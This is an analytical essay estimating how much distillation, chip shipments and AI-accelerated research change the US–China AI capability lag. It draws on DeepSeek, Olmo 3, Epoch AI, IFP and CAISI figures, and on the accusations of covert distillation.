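Both methods save compute because the student doesn't have to discover good answers by itself. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning alone. Over 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts, some tens of thousands of tokens long. To teach smaller models the same skill, DeepSeek used 800,000 samples that R1 had already written.

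At around 5,000 tokens each, those samples total 4 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on all of them once, at six operations per parameter per token, takes 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one five-thousandth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for R1. The student still needs a pre-trained base model, and the samples don't reduce the compute needed to pre-train it.

### How much compute distillation saves

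DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains the most useful experiment. The company trained four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's samples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives their scores on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition; MATH, which has easier competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each.

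| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 taught by R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 taught by R1 | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 taught by R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 taught by R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
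| Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | not public | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

DeepSeek trained the model in the second-to-last row with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The student of the same size, trained on R1's answers instead, scored 26 points higher on AIME and seven points higher on GPQA, with far less compute.

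How much compute a developer saves depends heavily on the test. The smallest student beats GPT-4o on MATH with a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters, but it scores 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would get 25%. Epoch AI estimates from these results that the method cuts pre-training compute by a factor of several on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but distrusts both figures because they differ so much. They likely differ because a small model can copy a way of working through a problem but has little room to store facts. Epoch AI also says these students learned from R1's full output probabilities, whereas DeepSeek says they were trained on generated samples. If DeepSeek is right, the results apply to followers that can buy only a leading model's text.

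The broader evidence is more limited. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model with 32 billion parameters that learned partly from machine-written reasoning. Its training used about one-sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen 3 32B. Because the two models are the same size, it also used about one-sixth of the compute. Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper bound on the contribution of distillation, since better data and other methods also helped.

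The bound is loose. Epoch AI writes that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size, but Ettinger and colleagues say only that it narrowed the gap to them. The final version scored 78.1% on AIME 2025 against 70.9% for Qwen 3 32B, but 57.5% against 67.3% on GPQA. Ettinger and colleagues also think Alibaba distilled the Qwen 3 models from its largest one, so the sixfold figure compares two models that were both trained on another model's outputs. The saving could be larger compared with a model trained without them.

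Epoch AI's other example is OpenAI's "mini" models. They respond so quickly that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. An outsider should expect to do worse, because OpenAI has complete access to the larger models.

From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of abilities, but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold shortage. A severalfold saving seems a reasonable central guess, but no one has measured it directly at the scale of a frontier model.

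### Gains that don't carry over to other tasks

Students improve most on the kind of problem the teacher demonstrates. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models*, a 2025 evaluation on practical tasks, found that training on R1's data raised logical reasoning scores by 9.5% for Qwen models and 19.9% for Llama models. Their overall scores rose by only 1.6% and 2.7%, and several models got worse at understanding text or extracting information from it.

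Very small datasets can produce impressive results on a single skill. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes s1-32B, which was trained on only 1,000 questions with worked solutions and beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) tested a Qwen2.5 model of the same size trained on that dataset against one trained on 800,000 samples from R1. Both scored about 60% on GPQA, but on AIME the model trained on the small dataset scored 37% and the other scored 83%. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so scores are noisy, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

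An analyst who applies the saving from a mathematics benchmark to a developer's whole model will greatly overestimate the total saving.

### What Chinese developers have done, and what Americans accuse them of

Some of this practice is undisputed because Chinese researchers have published it. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from o1 to build 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appeals to companies short of compute because they can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

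The accusations concern covert collection on a much larger scale. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic accused three developers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

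Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of product releases. Outsiders can't check this, because the post doesn't include the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with all three and supports chip controls. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

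If each exchange contained about 10,000 tokens, the figure Epoch AI uses, MiniMax collected around 130 billion tokens and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. MiniMax's total is over 30 times the amount DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen students. DeepSeek's is less than half that amount, so Claude's answers alone can explain little of its progress. But Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and grading can be valuable even when it produces few tokens.

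The US government made the same accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*.

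In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation as the core of the strategy of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They said that it shortens development and cuts the cost of training a frontier model.

The dates in the DeepSeek charge are inconsistent. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on the outputs of 12 American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. But R1 came out in January 2025, so some of the listed models could have contributed only to later versions, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after the stated period.

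At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called distillation a standard method and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted by Reuters. Later that month, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, notes that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. This does little to help a leading developer stay ahead, since the models it borrows from are usually weaker than its own best one.

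The parties also disagree about how much distillation matters. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to Congress in April 2026 that companies short of compute had turned to more efficient designs such as mixture-of-experts models. scaling01 accepts that distillation explains some of the progress but thinks outsiders don't know how much. It lists other explanations, including developers tuning their models to well-known public tests.

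The second view fits the experiments better. A several-fold saving in compute would help a lot, but it would not by itself turn a developer with a tenth of the compute into a close rival. Even if every accusation is true, the number of exchanges shows only how much data the companies collected. Estimating the benefit requires knowing how much worse their models would have been without that data.

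### Adding distillation to the formula

Let D be the factor by which distillation multiplies the follower's effective compute. If a follower reaches a given level of broad ability with a third of the compute it would otherwise need, D is 3. When the leader has r times the follower's compute and new algorithms spread instantly, the follower's lag in years is

lag = (ln r − ln D) / (g_C + g_A)

If compute grows 4.2-fold and efficiency threefold each year, a distillation multiplier of D = 3 cuts the lag of a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute from 10.9 months to 5.7. That 5.2-month reduction is nearly as large as the 5.9 months the follower would gain from 3.5 times the compute. The reduction happens only once, because a constant D doesn't make the follower improve any faster afterwards.

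If Chinese companies have been distilling American models since late 2024, their measured lag already reflects the gain from distillation, and subtracting another 5.2 months would count it twice. The catch-up rates from Scher's study also include this gain, because some of the efficient models he counted were probably trained on the outputs of stronger ones.

Distillation can't take the follower past the model it learns from, and collecting that model's answers and training on them takes time. If this takes three months, distillation can bring the follower within three months of the leader but no closer. The table shows the value of 3.5 times the compute under this limit.

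| D | Lag before the chips | Lag after the chips | Value of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no distillation | 10.9 months | 5.0 months | 5.9 months |
| 2 | 7.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

In the lower rows, distillation substitutes for additional chips. The follower can already get within about three months of the leader by distillation, so more compute helps little unless it is enough to train an equally good model without distillation. Far below that limit, D doesn't affect the value of chips, because it is a constant multiplier and cancels out.

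If American companies stopped distillation completely but the chips still went ahead, the follower's lag would shrink from 5.7 months to 5.0. The chips would slightly more than make up for the lost access.

### Models that followers can't reach

Leading developers can lengthen the three months by keeping their best models to themselves. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected partners. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had been using it since 24 February, and the public got Fable 5, which was about as capable and probably learned from Mythos, around 9 June. A follower that began collecting Fable 5's answers that day and finished training in five weeks would still have been almost five months behind Anthropic's own staff.

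Moonshot may have tried something close to this. The three US agencies say it used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced the model 37 days after Fable 5's release, so it could have used any such data only in the last stages of training. scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, still below Fable 5's 160.

If withholding raises the limit from three months to six, a follower with D = 3 starts six months behind, and 3.5 times the compute lets it narrow the gap to 5.0 months through its own training. The chips then gain it only one month, because they mostly replace what distillation was already providing. But the follower no longer depends on American companies selling it access.

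Leaders can also try to reduce D itself. The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Anthropic has built software to detect attempts to extract its models' reasoning, and shares information about suspicious accounts with other developers.

### Compute the follower still needs

A student model trained only on a teacher's outputs can improve further through its own reinforcement learning, which requires compute. DeepSeek skipped this stage when it trained the Qwen students but said that including it could raise their scores substantially. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that other researchers have since added it, raising the best AIME score from 28.9% to 43.1% for students with 1.5 billion parameters and from 55.5% to 69.8% for those with 7 billion.

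Olmo 3 shows the same pattern at a larger size. After learning from written reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.2% on AIME 2025. Another training stage followed by reinforcement learning raised the score to 72.5%, and running the reinforcement learning for about three times as long raised it to 78.1%. Ettinger and colleagues stopped there because they had run out of compute, although the model was still improving. They also still had to pre-train the model, which took about 47 of the 56 days they needed to build the original version on up to 1,024 H100s.

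New chips can therefore make distillation more productive by letting a follower train a larger student, which loses less of the teacher's capability, and run more reinforcement learning on top. Anthropic argues that companies need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, and that chip controls also limit distillation for this reason.

In the formula, this means that D rises with compute. Anthropic spent roughly 18 times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai did, if Z.ai kept spending at its first-half rate. A follower that faces a 20-fold compute gap and gets D = 2 from distillation trails by 10.9 months. If 3.5 times the compute also lets it raise D to 3, its lag falls to 3.1 months. The added compute then shortens the lag by almost eight months, compared with 5.9 if D stayed at 2.

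Whether chips and distillation replace or strengthen each other depends mainly on how far behind the follower starts. A developer close to the leader gains little from adding one to the other, while a small developer far behind can benefit fully from both. ByteDance and Alibaba are probably closer to the first case than Z.ai or MiniMax, which have much less compute.

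## What an infusion is worth when both sides keep adding chips

Most of the conversions so far hold the compute multiplier fixed, but the multiplier from a single shipment shrinks as the buyer's other compute supply grows. The leading developers also keep adding chips, and they increasingly use them to run AI systems that do research.

### How quickly a single shipment fades

Suppose a developer with a chip stock S receives a one-off infusion I, and its stock would otherwise grow s-fold each year. After t years the multiplier is

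m(t) = 1 + I / (S × s^t)

Suppose a developer starts with 1 unit of compute (S), receives a shipment of 2.5 units (I), and expands its other compute 2.5-fold a year (s). The shipment multiplies the developer's compute by 3.5 on the day it arrives. A year later the developer's other chips have grown to 2.5 units, so the shipment doubles its compute. After two years the multiplier is 1.4. If the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the shipment is worth 5.6 months of progress at first, 3.1 months after one year and 1.5 months after two.

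The table adds two variations. In one, a fifth of the shipment drops out of use each year. In the other, the developer's own supply grows only 1.5-fold a year.

| Years since delivery | Other supply grows 2.5-fold | Same, with a fifth of the shipment lost each year | Other supply grows 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5×, 5.6 months | 3.5×, 5.6 months | 3.5×, 5.6 months |
| 1 | 2.0×, 3.1 months | 1.8×, 2.6 months | 2.7×, 4.3 months |
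| 2 | 1.4×, 1.5 months | 1.3×, 1.0 month | 2.1×, 3.3 months |
| 3 | 1.2×, 0.7 months | 1.1×, 0.3 months | 1.7×, 2.5 months |

Ageing makes less difference than the growth of the buyer's other supply. A shipment lasts longest for a buyer that can get little else.

Ageing is easy to count twice. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, as owners used 1.6 times as many chips each year and each chip was 1.6 times as powerful. At that rate, leading chips would be about 2.6 times as powerful as an H200 after two years. But s already includes this improvement, because newer chips count for more H100-equivalents, so the ageing term should cover only chips that break down and chips that owners unplug because newer ones do more work with the same electricity.

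Owners who are short of compute seem slow to retire old chips. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) points out that the H200 will be two generations behind by the end of 2026. Yet Nvidia's executives said in February that even Hopper chips and much of the six-year-old Ampere generation were sold out in the cloud. The median H200 rental price rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025. Chinese companies are shorter of chips than American ones and have cheap electricity, so a loss of a fifth a year is probably too pessimistic for the first few years.

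### How fast each side's stock is growing

Growth of 2.5-fold a year is about right for the world as a whole. It matches the recent growth in the computing power of chips sold, and if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. Sales grew faster in 2023, roughly sixfold by Epoch AI's estimate. The apparent further slowdown since 2024 is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, arrives in volume. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all companies together had sold by the end of 2025.

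China's stock is growing more slowly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output and at most 6% within its uncertainty range. If smugglers bring in another 480,000, as in 2025, ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million grows to about 4.2 million, or 1.5 times as many. This leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers and any growth in rented capacity abroad, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

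Huawei may not be able to sustain even this. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States tightened its controls in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories. Half use a slower kind of memory that suits reading long prompts better than generating text. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supply would raise that to about 11%, but Epoch AI considers that much smuggling implausible. Huawei does better when measured by memory bandwidth, reaching 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

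The gap is already large. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Pilz and colleagues found 75% and 15% in early 2025. The drop in China's share may be an artefact of the different data, since Pilz and colleagues covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity and Epoch AI worked from customs records. Neither estimate of China's share includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

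Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. It also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest.

The AI Futures Project expected America's fivefold compute advantage of 2024 to last through 2027. It reasoned that Chinese companies spend about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones and pay around 60% more for the same compute. Those figures imply that American companies buy about 6.4 times as much compute, so by the project's own numbers the gap should widen a little.

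If the American stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the Chinese stock 1.5-fold, the ratio of American to Chinese compute rises by two-thirds each year. At 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, that adds about 2.3 months to China's lag every year, even if algorithms spread instantly. This assumes the leading developers in both countries keep similar shares of their country's chips. A one-off shipment that multiplied China's compute by 3.5 would cut the lag by 5.6 months at first. After about 20 months, the lag would return to its original length, but it would still be 3.7 months shorter than without the shipment.

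### Sales that keep pace with growth

A permanent 3.5-fold multiplier would produce a lasting shift in the lag, but maintaining it requires the imported chips to always equal 2.5 times the rest of the developer's stock. If the rest starts at 1 unit, the first delivery is 2.5 units. If the rest then grows 1.5-fold a year, the developer needs another 1.25 units of imports in the next year and 1.9 in the year after. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, the developer needs 3.75 units and then 9.4.

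China would need more than this to stop falling further behind. It would have to add 6.2 million H100-equivalents in 2027 to grow its stock 2.5-fold from about 4.2 million. Huawei and smugglers would supply about 1.4 million at their 2026 rates, leaving 4.9 million to come from elsewhere. McGuire's scenario, in which Nvidia sells China 4.5 million H200s in 2027, comes close to that number.

The licensing rule of January 2026 allows much less. IFP reads its cap as half of all the H200s shipped to American users since the chip went on sale, and estimates that this would allow about 790,000 H200s, or at most a million chips including AMD's equivalent. The cap rises with American purchases, but American buyers have moved on to newer chips, and Nvidia's sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. The rule therefore permits close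 to a one-off infusion. Permanent access would require officials to add newer chips to the list roughly as fast as Nvidia replaces old ones.

### What an exported chip costs the leader

Exports can also narrow the gap by reducing American supply. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a Blackwell B200 uses eight of the same kind. If memory is the scarce input, making four H200s means giving up three B200s. Since each B200 has 2.3 times the processing power of an H200, IFP calculates that for every H200 made for China, American buyers lose 1.7 times as much processing power as China gains. In memory bandwidth, they lose about 1.25 times as much as China gains.

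The estimate assumes that memory makers cannot produce any more of this memory, however much buyers offer, which is why IFP calls its figures maximum trade-offs. That assumption was close to true in early 2026, when all three large memory makers had sold their output for the year and Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of demand. The estimate also assumes that the memory would otherwise go into chips for American users. IFP offers good evidence for this. Nvidia moved production capacity from H200s to Rubin chips in March while it waited for Beijing to approve imports.

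The argument is much weaker for chips that already exist. Nvidia held about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and IFP found little public evidence that American customers wanted them at the going price. Selling those chips to China took few or no Blackwells away from American buyers. The 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made in early 2026 probably displaced newer chips. Sales that continue year after year depend entirely on new production, so American buyers lose chips mainly when China's access is permanent.

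That tradeoff also becomes less direct over time. Rubin uses a newer generation of memory, so it competes with the H200 for factory lines but not for finished parts. IFP expects such competition to matter more under sustained demand than during a short production run. The January rule requires applicants to certify that exports will not take capacity from American users, but gives no method for checking this. Epoch AI has since built a dataset that could help. Its *AI chip components documentation* describes how the dataset converts chip volumes into the memory, packaging and silicon wafers they use.

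Even at the full rate of 1.7, the American loss changes the lag less than China's gain does, because the lag depends on the proportional change in each country's stock. Suppose Nvidia makes a million H200s for China during 2026. China's stock at the end of the year rises from 4.2 million to 5.2 million H100-equivalents, which is worth just under one month at 15-fold annual growth. The American stock would be about 31 million if the United States received 72% of past sales and of Nvidia's 2026 output. Losing 1.7 million of it sets the United States back a quarter of a month. American companies would also get many of the lost B200s later, since IFP describes the effect as a delay in production.

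### When AI speeds up AI research

The value of a shipment also depends on how fast the frontier is moving, and AI systems now seem to be speeding it up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR based its finding of doubled speed at Anthropic on a benchmark that shows a 1.9-times speed-up since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes that the figure was about 1.7 before it included Anthropic's newest internal models. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls that judgment substantially uncertain.

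METR offers two explanations for why the speed-up is only 1.4 times across all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

At double speed, a one-off shipment that initially multiplies the buyer's compute by 3.5 is worth 2.8 months of progress on delivery. If the buyer's other supply grows 2.5-fold a year, that value falls to 1.5 months after one year and 0.7 after two.

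The acceleration does not immediately lengthen a follower's backward-looking lag. A follower seven months behind in October 2025 reached the leader's October level around May 2026. Until then it was covering progress the leader had made before the speed-up, so its lag stayed at seven months even as the gap in ability grew. After May, the lag depends on whether the follower also speeds up. If it kept its old pace while the frontier moved twice as fast, its lag would grow by half a month every month and exceed ten months by December 2026. If the frontier moved 1.4 times as fast, the lag would be about nine months by then.

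Anthropic's *2028* argues that the leader's advantage then builds on itself, in its words that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". More chips allow more experiments and run more AI researchers, which find better methods, and these make the next AI researchers better. The ideas-production model makes the condition for this precise. In that model algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate g_A = δ × X^λ / A^β, where X is research input. If AI systems did all the research, the number of them a company could run would rise with both its chips and the efficiency of its software, so X would be proportional to C × A. Substituting this gives

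g_A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement speeds up the next, even with a fixed stock of chips. If λ is smaller, progress slows unless the stock keeps growing. Published estimates of λ/β range from 0.83 to 1.89, so either case could apply.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's finding convinced him that better models add much more labour than he had thought. He changed his mind only slightly about whether labour can keep raising output without more chips. A doubling of speed without a compute shortage rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later. Some methods work only at larger scales, so a company that can't grow its training runs would miss them. Lorica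 reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck coming in the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of this question.

Even a strong loop doesn't by itself make the lag grow in months. Suppose a follower always has the chips that the leader had 12 months earlier, and each does all its own research. The follower then repeats the leader's history a year late, including any acceleration, and stays 12 months behind. But those 12 months represent a larger difference in ability as progress speeds up. The leader has 15 times the follower's effective compute at the old pace and 225 times at double that pace.

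The lag itself could lengthen if the compute ratio widens, as it seems to be doing, or if the leaders stop their methods and models from spreading. At the growth rates above, the lag would grow by 4.3 months a year instead of 2.3 if Chinese developers had to rely entirely on their own research. A follower that can use a leader's model as a research assistant shares some of the speed-up, and Anthropic says Chinese companies already use American models this way.

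### The claim of a 12 to 24 month lead

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it "may be possible to lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028. It estimated that the American lead was then several months or more. The longer lead, it says, depends on governments stopping chip smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad, tightening controls on chipmaking equipment, and disrupting distillation. Anthropic doesn't derive the 12-to-24-month figure, but it cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute with stronger restrictions.

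The lag formula can show whether that is enough. The table compares the 11-fold advantage with the current one, which Epoch AI's shares imply is about 7.2-fold. It uses assumed growth of 4.2-fold a year in the frontier's compute and threefold a year in its algorithmic efficiency.

| How the leader's methods reach the follower | 7.2 times the compute | 11 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 9.3 months | 11.4 months |
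| After six months | 12.0 months | 14.0 months |
| Not at all | 16.5 months | 20.1 months |

The claim is therefore plausible at past growth rates, but chip controls alone would leave the lead near or below the bottom of Anthropic's range. Most of that range requires methods to spread slowly. If the frontier moves twice as fast and methods still spread immediately, an 11-fold advantage in compute gives a lead of 5.7 months. If methods don't spread at all, the lead stays at 20 months however fast the frontier moves. Distillation, which the table leaves out, would shorten the lead in every row.

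Anthropic also says that most past gains in AI capability came from using more compute. But Greenblatt estimates that algorithms account for 60–80% of progress, and METR concludes that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's own acceleration. The larger the share of progress that comes from algorithms, the more a lasting lead depends on keeping them secret.

Anthropic would benefit from the policies it recommends, which would slow its Chinese competitors and leave more of the scarce chips for American companies. This doesn't make its estimate wrong. For the estimate's central premise, Anthropic puts Huawei's 2026 computing output at 4% of Nvidia's, which is close to Epoch AI's independent figure. The November rule on foreign data centres has also partly met one of Anthropic's conditions.

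How long such a lead would last depends on Chinese chipmaking. The AI Futures Project thinks weak enforcement would leave America with a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030, while strict enforcement could preserve a strong lead to 2035 and beyond. Epoch AI's later study of Huawei makes it look unlikely that China would catch up that fast. Even if China's capacity for making high-bandwidth memory grew 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. If the American lead does disappear by 2030, imported chips, rented data centres or the spread of American methods are more likely causes than Chinese factories.

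## Checking the estimates against the measured US–China lag

Chinese and American models have been evaluated on the same tests for years, so analysts can compare the lag formula's estimates with the measured lag. If American developers have ten times the compute, algorithmic advances spread immediately, and the frontier's effective compute grows 12.6-fold a year, Chinese models should trail by about 11 months. On the ECI, they have trailed by about seven months. The difference matters for chip sales because whatever shortened the lag may also change the value of extra chips.

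### The record since 2023

Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

Part of that variation comes from the timing of releases. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 145.3 in late July 2025, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed on 16 April, a little over three months earlier. The main Chinese releases of the following autumn, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, also scored about 145, so DeepSeek-V3.2 trailed by seven and a half months when it came out on 1 December. Under the formula, those two lags would mean that America's effective compute advantage more than doubled in four months, which is implausible. The lag grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model arrives, then drops in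 a day, so measuring it on launch day gives the lowest value in the cycle.

The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2, a range equal to more than five months of frontier progress at 14 points a year.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a front-end coding test, and that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China lagged by six to eight months.

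scaling01 measured K3 on two indices and got very different answers. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the ECI its preliminary score fell between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, depending on which of the two models the analyst counts from. Lines fitted through each country's best models smooth out the luck of release dates, and they give longer lags, 2.9 months on the first index and 6.1 on the ECI. The lines also disagree about the future. On the Artificial Analysis index Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027, and on the ECI they never do.

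scaling01 expected the fastest-improving Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview almost nine months after its release, with a range of roughly seven to 12 months. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind the frontier and guessed six. He thought it was closer to the frontier in its later training stages than in pre-training.

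The two indices weight benchmarks differently. By scaling01's count, tests of agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which does not adjust for how hard each test is. K3 is strong on these tests, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. The ECI adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty, so success on easy tests adds little. The ECI is the better guide to general capability, while the Artificial Analysis index is more relevant to a company choosing a coding assistant.

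An index also becomes outdated. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to an era and that measuring all models on one fixed set is a mistake. But when publishers replace old tests with harder ones, scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable. K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index in July (Counterpoint Research, 2026). Artificial Analysis then changed the tests, and in October K3 scored 44 (Schock, 2026, *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*).

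### What the US government measured

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and put it about eight months behind the US frontier. The same month, Caixin Global reported Stanford's finding of a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models.

CAISI's method resembles the ECI's, except that it estimates a difficulty for each task instead of each benchmark. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

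p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI fitted the abilities to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each additional 200 points on its scale triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any task were roughly 13 times as high.

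DeepSeek's own results imply a shorter lag than CAISI's. V4 was about level with the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the tests in DeepSeek's technical report, but it resembled the eight-month-old GPT-5 on CAISI's tests. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests, scoring 97% against 100% on a school mathematics competition and 90% against 96% on GPQA. It did much worse on questions that outsiders could not easily train for, scoring 44% against 78% on a private software test and 46% against 79% on a mostly private set of abstract puzzles.

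CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag deserves more weight than DeepSeek's estimate of two months. CAISI may not be neutral, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. But it settled its list of tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check for errors in its set-up.

### The newest figures

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave a score of 46 to 47, 11 to 12 points below the best closed models. Artificial Analysis may have revised its tests again, or the lower figure may come from a setting in which the model reasons for less time.

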